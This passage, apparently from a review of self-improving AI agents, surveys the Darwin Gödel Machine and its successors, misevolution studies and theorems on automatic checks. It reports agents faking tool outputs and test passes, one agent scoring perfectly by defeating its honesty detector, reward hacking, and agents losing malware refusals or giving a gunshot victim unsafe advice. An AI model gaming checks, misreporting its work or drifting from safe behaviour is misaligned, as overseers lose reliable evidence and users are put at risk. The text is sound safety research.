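2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the attempted solution and the test results.
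3. The same model proposes one general feature and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
4. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
5. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and if it then solves over 40% and ranks among the archive's top two, it attempts a further 140.
6. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

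The draw in step 1 gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the weaker agent is almost three times as likely to become the next parent.

To pass step 6, a child only has to remain capable of further changes, even if it scores no higher than its parent. Only about half of the children passed. Scores later influence which agents have more children and which agent people choose at the end. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents, so requiring a higher score at every step would have eliminated its lineage.

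Accepting changes on test scores would be reckless in a Gödel machine, which permanently hands control to its successor. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the parent agent in its archive, so a bad child agent usually wastes only the resources used to test it.

Four parts of the system stayed fixed and formed a protected layer: the language models' parameters, the benchmark, the instructions to o1, and the search procedure that chooses parents and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that also retrain their own language model, but left this for later because of the computation it would need.

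### What eighty iterations achieved in 2025

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of problems reported in real Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which consists of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot figures in this table come from a 50-task subset that guided the search.

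| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent wrote every change, later agents' better coding skills never helped to produce the next version, and progress slowed. Removing the archive slowed progress more, almost to a stop, because one poor change handicapped everything built on it. A run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, so Zhang and colleagues checked the system's stability on Polyglot, which was cheaper. Three runs there averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

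The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50-task subset but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. Some of the best agent's apparent gain was therefore luck or a fit to those 50 tasks, as one would expect when a search picks the highest of many scores. This is a mild form of the gap between a system's true score, which is how good it really is by its designers' standard, and its measured score, which is how good a limited test indicates it is.

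Most of the changes were the kind a human programmer might make. The system learned to view and replace individual lines instead of whole files, to attempt a task several times, and to have a language model choose the best attempt. These improvements sometimes carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only about one percentage point over the original on either of two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence of general improvement, but the second is weak evidence.

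Scores have since risen substantially. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a system by Liu and colleagues that solved 78.3% of a 60-task SWE-bench subset with a different model.

### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to make an agent more honest. In long sessions, the agent's language model sometimes wrote as though it had used a tool when it had not. For example, it might report that a set of tests had all passed and include an invented printout of the results.

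The researchers wrote an automatic detector for these false claims, scored each version from 0 to 2, and ran the search for 150 iterations. One descendant scored 1.67 by finding real ways to reduce the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did so by defeating the detector. It changed something it was instructed to leave alone, and the underlying fault remained.

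Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. They found that it happened more often when the agent could see the checking functions, which were hidden from it in this run.

The perfect score breaks the most basic of the four guarantees, that every accepted change is an improvement, because the measured score rose to its maximum while the true score did not. The guarantee that safety carries over from one version to the next also fails, because it requires every step to be sound. Agents can also lose safe behaviour by learning from their own work, without gaming the score. The changes remained partly auditable because the modification was in readable code and people could see what it did.

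Requiring proof would not necessarily have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's utility function were the detector's score, the machine might well prove that defeating the detector was useful. Hiding the checks is easier than requiring proof and evidently reduces the problem, but it cannot guarantee that every accepted change is a real improvement.

The main experiment had a similar weakness. The log that o1 read in step 2 included the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, so o1 could have proposed changes that built the answers into the agent. Zhang and colleagues told o1 to propose only general features, inspected the changes by hand, and found no sign of memorised answers. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) later used a language model to audit published runs. The model flagged suspect changes in more than half of the Darwin Gödel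 Machine's iterations, though it makes errors.

### Isolation and the other precautions

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment (a sandbox) with limited network access and a strict time limit. They recorded the ancestry and code of each version and monitored the changes. The agents' only task was to improve at programming benchmarks, and they could modify only their own Python code. Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour.

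The idea of isolating AI systems predates coding agents of this kind. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) wrote that isolation should let researchers safely test a system they do not fully understand and ensure that they can trust the results. They imagined an AI that plays Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. It finds bugs in the game, uses them to reach the software that runs the game, and then runs code on the host computer, because each step raises its score.

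Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted more than a barrier around the system. Their container would protect its log files from the system inside, include alarms that the system could not remove or inspect closely, and return the hardware to a clean state after each test. They also noticed that developers learn whether a system is safe to test by testing it, which is circular. They expected cheap containment measures to be inadequate for an advanced AI that had shown it could improve itself.

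In the experiment on false claims, nothing escaped the sandbox, but the result was worthless because the detector depended on something the agent could alter. A stronger sandbox would not have fixed this. The remedy is to produce the evidence for a score outside the code that the agent can edit.

Isolation can also fail to contain a system, as it did in the test environments of several developers in 2026. One of them, Anthropic, examined its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

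The time limit stops an agent that gets stuck or consumes too many resources, but a harmful change may take only a second to run. The record of ancestry is more useful, but only once someone has found a flaw. They can then trace it to the version that introduced it, identify every descendant that inherited it, and go back to an earlier agent. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) shows that flaws planted in a benchmark can pass into the evolved agents and persist through later rounds of evolution.

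People could realistically oversee the experiment because it produced only about 80 versions in two weeks. Oversight becomes harder as versions multiply and the code grows more complicated, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce logic that people cannot interpret. They suggest giving future systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. That part would still face the problem they found in their own experiment, because protecting an evaluator from modification does not make the evidence it receives reliable.

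These precautions limited what could go wrong during the experiment, but they do not show that the final agent is safe to use elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues did not deploy the agents they produced.

### Choosing better ancestors

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by correlating the measure that guided the search with the best score an agent's descendants later achieved. The correlation was only 0.29 on a 60-task SWE-bench subset and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

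Their system scores an agent by the combined pass rate of the agent and all its descendants, which is their total tests passed divided by their total tests attempted. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its descendants pass 40 of 120, while agent B passes 24 of 60 and its descendants pass 66 of 120. A does better on its own tests, but the search favours B because its combined pass rate is 50%, against 39% for A. When calculated without counting the target itself, this measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with later success. When every agent counts equally, regardless of how many tests it and its descendants attempted, the measure's lead on the SWE-bench subset is much smaller, at 0.51 against 0.41.

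Starting from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computation is more convincing, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of a family's prospects would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that every modification uses one unit of it. The real system can only estimate those prospects from past tests. The theorem gives the search a better foundation, but it doesn't make the agents it produces safer. Harm done along the way is not counted when only the final agent's test performance matters.

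### Hidden evaluations

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, has a stricter test for accepting changes. It improves agents that do AI research, such as training a model to meet a target. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let each agent see one set of scores while it worked, then graded its solutions on data it never saw. A rewritten agent replaced the current version only if it scored higher on the unseen data.

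In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. On a separate family of tasks, the rate of reward hacking, meaning higher scores without a matching gain on the real objective, fell from 55% to 32%, although the selection process did not measure reward hacking. This is encouraging evidence for hidden evaluations, but an agent that games about a third of its tasks is still far from trustworthy.

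The loop was also less self-contained than its name suggests, because in the main run the engineers' agent wrote the changes, rather than the agent being improved. When Srikanth and colleagues gave that job to one of the evolved agents, it produced further improvements, but they could not show that it did the job better than the engineers' agent.

### Editing the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for finding improvements, and the system could not change them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit. A hyperagent is a single editable program in which one part does the task and another modifies the whole program, including itself.

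The results suggest that such a system can become better at making improvements. Hyperagents evolved for two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot. The experimenters then moved the evolved program to the new task of grading olympiad mathematics solutions and froze the part that makes modifications. Within 50 iterations it produced a grader with a score of 0.630, while the original program's median score was 0.0. Transferring only the part that makes modifications worked almost as well. Among other changes, the evolved program had added a memory of past attempts and a way of tracking performance.

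The original program scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to format them correctly. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown improvement that accelerates or continues without limit. Part of the work took place at Meta, so a leading laboratory had tried such a loop by 2026, but only on benchmarks. Hyperagents ran on language models that they did not retrain, as did the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and AIDE².

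The protected layer became smaller, but hyperagents still could not change the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, how parents were chosen. These limits were partly meant to prevent agents from gaming their evaluation. In a side experiment, hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Their average score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so protecting the rule did not measurably lower scores.

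*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) also lets the evaluators evolve. One evaluator stays frozen for a period and grades every agent, while possible replacements compete on a held-out set of cases with known answers. Replacing evaluators could keep the test useful as agents learn to exploit it. But the method then relies on the known answers as its fixed standard, and a new evaluator that matches them may still make mistakes on cases they do not cover. Each replacement also changes the test that agents must pass, so evidence about the old test does not automatically apply to the new one.

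## Agents that lose safe behaviour as they learn from their own work

The agent that defeated its detector in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment raised its score by objective hacking. An agent can also become less safe by getting better at its work, without cheating on any test. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*: self-improvement that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful results.

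The researchers tested four ways an agent can change as it learns from its own work. It can retrain its own language model, build up a memory of past work, add tools that it wrote or found online, or change its workflow, the series of steps it follows for each task. In most of the tests, nobody attacked the agent while it learned. The researchers then sent it harmful requests, such as requests for malware, and compared its responses before and after learning.

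### Retraining the model

Shao and colleagues examined this route in models that other researchers had already trained to improve themselves. Four came from Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them, and earns rewards when running the code confirms its answers. The starting models were general and coding versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The table gives the share of responses that a judge rated safe across 400 harmful requests, and the share of 160 malware requests that the model refused.

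| Starting model | Safe responses, before and after | Malware refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion | 64.0% → 59.5% | Not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | Not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The losses in the middle column are modest, but both coding models almost stopped refusing to write malware. The smaller one refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and one afterwards. Its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 54.0% to 72.6%, so the training worked by its designers' own measure. When Shao and colleagues ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually, which is consistent with drift.

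The problems and solutions the model generated were ordinary, harmless coding tasks. Shao and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter coding model to imitate its correct solutions instead of rewarding it for them, and the share of safe responses fell further, to 52.25%. They suggest that pressure to perform is the root cause. Both methods apply that pressure, so the comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that harmless data is enough to cause the loss and that the training method affects its size. Their broader explanation is that developers add safe behaviour late in training, and it may be shallow enough for any later training to overwrite.

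SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, sets itself harder tasks as it improves. After training, the share of 140 risky situations in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On phishing websites, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. Before training, it refused to insert a horrifying picture into a video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it complied. Part of the rise may reflect greater skill at tasks such as video editing, which lets the agent complete unsafe actions it previously couldn't. But unsafe intentions, which Shao and colleagues counted separately, also became more common in most categories.

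### Remembering what worked

Reading notes on earlier tasks can change an agent's behaviour without changing its model. SE-Agent, a coding agent, extracts strategies from its past attempts and consults them in new ones. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds on 50 programming problems, using the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, and the share it solved rose from 46% to 60%. With those strategies available, its refusal rate for malware requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

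Another experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case included a manually written memory of past interactions, with customers' ratings and the success rate of each available action. In the medical cases, reassuring patients had succeeded 99% of the time, while sending them to an emergency room had succeeded 1% of the time because patients with false alarms had complained about the trip. When a user then reported having been shot in the chest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro advised rest and deep breathing.

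Without the memory, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe response. With it, the automatic judge rated 14 of GPT-5's 40 responses unsafe and 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40, in a run that people also checked. The other five models fell in between. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, because the agent pursues high ratings at the expense of the person it is supposed to help.

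Memory can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 60 rounds, then began giving refunds indiscriminately. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. Anyone watching only the trend in its safety scores would have had no warning.

### Writing and borrowing tools

To test tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and the agent could save the program it wrote. The second was similar but could involve a danger, such as an archive built to write files outside its folder. On average, agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely, with rates from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Sometimes the saved tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool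 without the necessary checks. The tests show that agents rely on their own insecure code, but they can't show whether the agents became less safe because they didn't measure safety beforehand.

A tool that an agent writes for one task can be dangerous when the agent reuses it for another. In one handmade example, an agent had to make a test directory identical to a development directory, so it wrote a tool that copied files across and deleted any that the development directory lacked. When it later had to update one database file on a live system, it chose the same tool, which would have deleted all the other configuration files.

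To test borrowed tools, the researchers planted malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to package them as tools. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.27% to 7.28%. This experiment does include an attacker, and it tests whether models detect hidden threats more than whether they learn badly.

### Changing the workflow

AFlow searches for the workflow that scores best on a set of tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on coding problems using Qwen2.5-72B, starting from a workflow with a single step that generated an answer. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. The refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

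The winning workflow, which generated three answers and selected one, looked harmless. When it was asked for a program to send spam from hijacked computers, two of its answers only printed a message claiming to have contacted the controlling server. The third answer contained code to connect to that server and receive commands, and the selection step selected this answer because it followed the request most fully.

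A rough calculation shows how such a step could remove refusals. Suppose each answer has an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the selection step always prefers a program to a refusal. The workflow then refuses only when all three answers are refusals, which has a probability of 0.363³, or 4.8%. The measured rate was 5.6%. The refusal rate could therefore have fallen because the model had three chances to comply, without the model becoming any more willing to write malware.

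### Why checking the logic would not help

The medical agent's mistake was to assume that what had satisfied patients with minor complaints would also suit someone with a gunshot wound. A program that checked each step of its reasoning would find no error. Every record in the agent's memory could be accurate, its premises do not contradict each other, and it correctly applied its rule of choosing the action with the best track record.

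That step is induction, and it failed because the new case differed from the old ones in a relevant way. An axiom linking past patients to future ones, like the one the Gödel machine needed for its second lever, would make the argument valid, but here the axiom would be false. Judging success by ratings made the problem worse, because a rating is a measured score and the patient's survival is closer to the true score.

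The same kind of generalisation takes place in retraining, though without a stated argument. The model was meant to attempt every coding problem that Absolute Zero posed. Nothing in that experience distinguished "attempt the task" from "attempt the task if it is harmless", so the habit of attempting could extend to requests for malware. A gate that demanded proof would be as impractical here as for the hospital's X-ray network.

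### How much safety the mitigations restored

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each route except self-written tools. They gave the retrained model 1,000 further examples of safe behaviour. They told the agent with a memory to treat its notes as references and decide independently. They added an instruction to the workflow's selection step to avoid unsafe answers. They also asked models to assess a borrowed project's safety before packaging it.

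| Route and model | Measure | Before | After | With remedy | Share of loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, general 7-billion model | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Malware refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Workflow, Qwen2.5-72B | Malware refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
| Borrowed tools, Qwen3-235B | Malicious projects refused | No figure | 7.28% | 69.0% | – |

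None of the three systems with a starting figure returned to that level. The memory instruction reduced attack success only from 20.6% to 13.1%, and unsafe responses in the 40 rating cases only from 71.8% to 51.4%. Without memory, there had been no unsafe responses in those cases. Coding performance stayed at 60%. For self-written tools, Shao and colleagues propose a security scan before the agent saves a tool and another check before each reuse, but they did not test either.

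The workflow remedy is also reactive. AFlow's search created the selection step, so the designers could add a warning there only after finding the fault. A new search might create a different step with a different fault.

### Newer models and independent tests

Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026). The two papers share several authors, so the replication is not independent. The table shows the total number of unsafe responses in the 40 memory cases for five of the models. The last column shows the total after the researchers added a warning to the prompt.

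| Model | No memory | With memory | With memory and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Kimi K2 | 6 | 26 | 26 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 5 | 31 | 33 |

The customer service cases provide the clearest evidence. Ten of the 11 models gave at most one unsafe response in ten without memory, but nine or ten out of ten with it. The sales cases are weaker evidence, because the same ten models already behaved unsafely in 40% to 80% of them without memory.

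In the tool tests, the models reused tools unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases and accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects. A safety reminder reduced acceptance from 95.0% to 2.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86.2% to 3.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 88.2% to 86.8% for Kimi K2. Kimi K2 also reused tools unsafely more often after the reminder, in 52% of cases instead of 40%, but this is a difference of only three cases out of 25.

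A separate team, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found the strongest evidence that harmless experience alone can make agents less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, they let agents built on seven models collect memories only from harmless web and household tasks. All seven agents then carried out more harmful requests on all three safety benchmarks. On one web benchmark, the GPT-4o agent went from carrying out 37% of harmful requests to 50%. Safety did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps.

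Longer prompts can also change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38%, compared with 51% when it had collected memories continuously. They attribute the effect to a bias towards acting, because the memories describe how to complete tasks but never when to stop. Retrieving more memories made safety worse. In a minority of cases, though, the agent was no more willing to cause harm than before. The memories had only corrected the format of its output, so a harmful attempt that would previously have failed now succeeded.

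Adding memories of refusals limited the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they overgeneralised towards refusal.

### When harm reaches harmless tasks

The tests with harmful requests do not show whether an agent would harm a user who asked for nothing wrong. In August 2026, Mao, Zhao and colleagues studied this in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, using agents that save procedures, called skills, for later use. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard method. When someone later asks for the usual scripts, the agent again installs the one that sends out the files.

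The researchers combined four agents with several learning methods, for 21 combinations. Half of the 18 learning tasks were malicious. The researchers then cleared everything except the saved skills and set three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them, and 15 caused harm. The average rate of harm was 13.1%, and it fell to 1.5% when harmless tasks replaced the malicious learning tasks.

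Mao and colleagues found that harmless experience rarely led agents to do harm unprompted, which qualifies the claim that misevolution needs no attacker. This does not contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that harmless experience made agents more willing to obey harmful requests. The risk is more serious when an agent serves many people, because it can turn one user's malicious request into a routine that it applies to everyone else.

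Mao and colleagues also built a defence, SafeEvolve. It rates the risk of each new skill, deletes or narrows the unsafe parts, and retires skills that later lead to harm. On one agent, it reduced the harm rate from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks completed in the new session fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A variant that tests each repaired skill for usefulness kept completion at 52.0%, with a harm rate of 5.3%.

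### Artificial tests and stronger models

One objection to the 40 memory cases is that the researchers set the agents up to fail. They wrote success rates as lopsided as 99% and 1%, and the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so an agent that sought high ratings was partly following instructions. Under the prompt that Shao and colleagues published for a simulated customer, only a seller who lies about the product gets high marks. Real customers would produce a more mixed record, so these cases show what a badly biased memory can do but not how often one arises.

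The objection is weaker against the other experiments. Other researchers trained the Absolute Zero models to become better at reasoning, SE-Agent wrote its own notes while fixing software, and the agents that learned from harmless web tasks used published memory methods. All of them became less safe. The harmful requests were still artificial, but the systems received the same ones before and after learning.

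An experiment on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, suggests that the content of the experience also matters. Liu and colleagues let agents browse the network for 48 hours and rewrite the files that guide their behaviour. They gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them with 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often on all four, though on two the difference was a single attack. On the weakest model, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%. Of Moltbook's 100 most popular posts, 34 were about safety, so the agents had read a lot of advice on caution.

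The results do not show that resistance to misevolution grows steadily with model capability. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 23 unsafe responses in the original 40 memory cases, and its successor gave none in the replication. Gemini's count fell from 39 with 2.5 Pro to 31 with 3 Pro, while GPT's rose from 14 with GPT-5 to 25 with GPT-5.2. Differences in set-up may account for some of these changes, because the two papers report different behaviour in the sales cases even without memory.

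Some models check whether past cases fit the present one. In a case involving a gunshot victim, Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call emergency services and noted that the poor ratings seemed to come from cases that were not emergencies. Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes trigger a model's safety training, which would explain why most models did better in finance than in customer service. This explanation does not hold for every model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all ten medical cases.

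A model that keeps its safe behaviour on one route may still lose it on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no unsafe responses in the memory cases, reused its own tools unsafely in 40% of cases, and a safety reminder made no difference. After collecting memories of harmless household tasks, it carried out 39.0% of harmful household requests, up from 30.1%.

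## What no automatic check of self-modifications can guarantee

The people who trained the coding models could have caught some of these losses by measuring how often each version refused to write malware and rejecting the versions that almost stopped refusing. But each such test covers only one kind of loss. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Brian Moser and colleagues, uses three results from the theory of computation, all more than 70 years old, to prove that no automatic gate can judge every possible change correctly.

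### Questions that no program can always answer

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or might never stop.

Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no program that always halts can answer every instance of it correctly. Some instances can still be easy, such as whether a program that prints one line and ends will halt.

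In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as never outputting a dose above 10 milligrams. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, or how fast the program runs. For example, running a program for 1,000 steps shows whether it answers a particular input within that limit.

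Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem implies that a programmer can write a program that uses its own complete code. Such a program can pass its code to a checker and then act on the checker's answer.

### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

Moser and colleagues treat an agent as a program. Its true score is 1 if, on input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 if it gives a different output or runs forever. Replacing program p with program q is an improvement if q has the higher score.

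The gate is a program that receives the code of p and q and always halts with "accept" or "reject". The following proof shows that no gate can be both sound (accepting only improvements) and complete (accepting every improvement).

1. Take any gate V, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a program q that runs V on the pair (p, q), using its own code. If V accepts, q outputs 0. If V rejects, q outputs 1. The recursion theorem guarantees that q exists, and q halts because V always does.
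3. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores no higher than p. V has accepted a change that is not an improvement, so it is not sound.
4. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and scores higher than p. V has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

V cannot give the right answer about q even with q's full code. If V ran q before answering, q would start by running V, which would run q again, and so on. Since V has to halt, it must answer without running q to completion.

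The proof holds for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. The theorem therefore also applies to a score such as expected reward in a simulated world, provided no time limit is part of the score.

With p fixed, the theorem nearly restates Rice's, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* credits Wiedermann with making the point about improvement in 2012. The newer proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate. Like the agent that raised its honesty score by disabling the detector, this candidate exploits the check instead of doing better work.

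### Searching, guessing and keeping secrets

A gate that chooses among proposals instead of judging each one cannot be fully reliable either. Moser and colleagues prove that no search program can take a proposer's code and always return an improvement when the proposer offers one. In their proof, the proposer offers a program q, followed by endless copies of the old program p. When q runs, it first runs the search on this same proposer. If the search picks q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the search picks a copy of p or nothing, q outputs 1, and the search has missed the only improvement.

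Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, halts however they fall, and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time for every pair of programs. A program without randomness could run the gate on every possible sequence of flips, calculate the exact chance of acceptance, and accept whenever that chance was at least one half. This program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist.

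Hiding the gate's code can stop a proposer from building the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists. Secrecy is a useful defence against a particular proposer, as it was in the experiment with hidden checking functions, but it weakens over time because a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions or from a reviewer's comments. The same proof also applies to a gate with a memory, since for any state the memory is in, there is a candidate the gate will misjudge.

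Preventing the proposer from learning anything about the gate does not restore the guarantee. Moser and colleagues note that this blocks their self-referential construction, but the halting problem still rules out a gate that is always correct. Suppose the proposer goes through all programs T and, for each one, offers the candidate "run T, then output 1". This candidate improves on p exactly when T halts. A gate that judged all these candidates correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, even though the proposer used no knowledge of the gate to generate them.

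### Consulting a person

The theorems do not apply to a gate that refers decisions to a person, because such a gate is not a program that always halts. Moser and colleagues call this "a design lesson rather than a loophole", since the theorems limit only what automation can guarantee on its own.

Human reviewers may also be unable to judge every self-modification correctly. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) defends the physical Church–Turing thesis, according to which no physical process can compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not. Fox applies the thesis to intelligent machines, but it also covers people, since they are physical too. If the thesis is true, a committee that followed a fixed procedure and always reached a verdict could not judge every change correctly either.

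The better reason to consult people is that they have information the gate lacks. A nurse can point out that a faster delivery robot now blocks the lift, even if nobody included lifts in the test. People can also postpone a decision, which the gate in the theorem is not allowed to do. But people are slow, so if a system proposed thousands of changes a day, they could examine only a few.

### What a proof-based gate misses

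A gate can trivially be made sound by rejecting every change, or complete by accepting every change. A more useful sound gate accepts a change only with a valid proof that the change is an improvement, as in the Gödel machine. If its axioms are true, this gate accepts only improvements, but it also rejects infinitely many of them.

A gate that accepts a self-modification only when there is a proof that it is an improvement will miss infinitely many real improvements. A program can list every change the gate would accept by checking all possible proofs in order of length, but no program can list every real improvement. Replacing a program p with one known to succeed is an improvement exactly when p fails, and p can fail by running forever. With a complete list of improvements, one could determine whether any p succeeds by running p while watching the list for its replacement, which would solve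 the halting problem. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to its list would give a complete list, which no program can produce.

With this simple score, the gate misses only some replacements of programs that run forever, and an engineer would replace such programs anyway after waiting long enough. If the old program stops with a wrong answer and the new one outputs 1, both runs are finite, so even a modest set of axioms can prove the improvement. Missed improvements are more serious if the score requires a correct answer on every input, because the gate will then miss some programs that are always right, even when the old program has a known fault.

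### A guarantee within fixed limits

Moser and colleagues also prove a positive result under three limits: the number of proposals the gate considers, the time a proposer may take to produce each one, and the number of steps, T, that each candidate may run. The measured score is 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise.

The gate now tests the old program and then each candidate for T steps each, and returns the first candidate with a higher measured score than the old program. It always halts, returns only candidates that raise the measured score, and finds one whenever the proposals within the limits include one. Moser and colleagues checked this theorem and the two impossibility theorems with the proof checker Lean.

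The candidate from the impossibility proof fails here because it has to run the gate inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can differ between decisions, but the gate must be able to calculate them in advance.

The result also extends, under strict conditions, to agents that act in an environment. The agent must have finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of turns and a cap on computation at each turn. The gate must also be given the exact probabilities of what the environment will do. A board game with dice can meet these conditions, but a hospital can't, because nobody knows the exact probabilities of what patients and staff will do.

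### Five accepted changes and a falling true score

A guarantee about the measured score does not prevent drift. Moser and colleagues show this with a series of programs that can be worked out in full for ten tasks. The true score counts the tasks a program eventually solves, while the measured score counts only those it solves within T steps.

The original program solves all ten tasks, but it idles for T + 1 steps before each answer, so its measured score is 0. Each change makes the program solve one more task immediately and stop solving another that it used to solve slowly.

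| Accepted changes | Solved in time | Solved late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate is sound and complete for the measured score, so it accepts all five changes, and the final program solves half as many tasks as the original. This happens even though no one has tried to deceive the gate and none of the programs refers to it. A coding agent could drift in the same way if its developers stopped every test after ten minutes. It might get faster at small repairs while learning to abandon any that take an hour.

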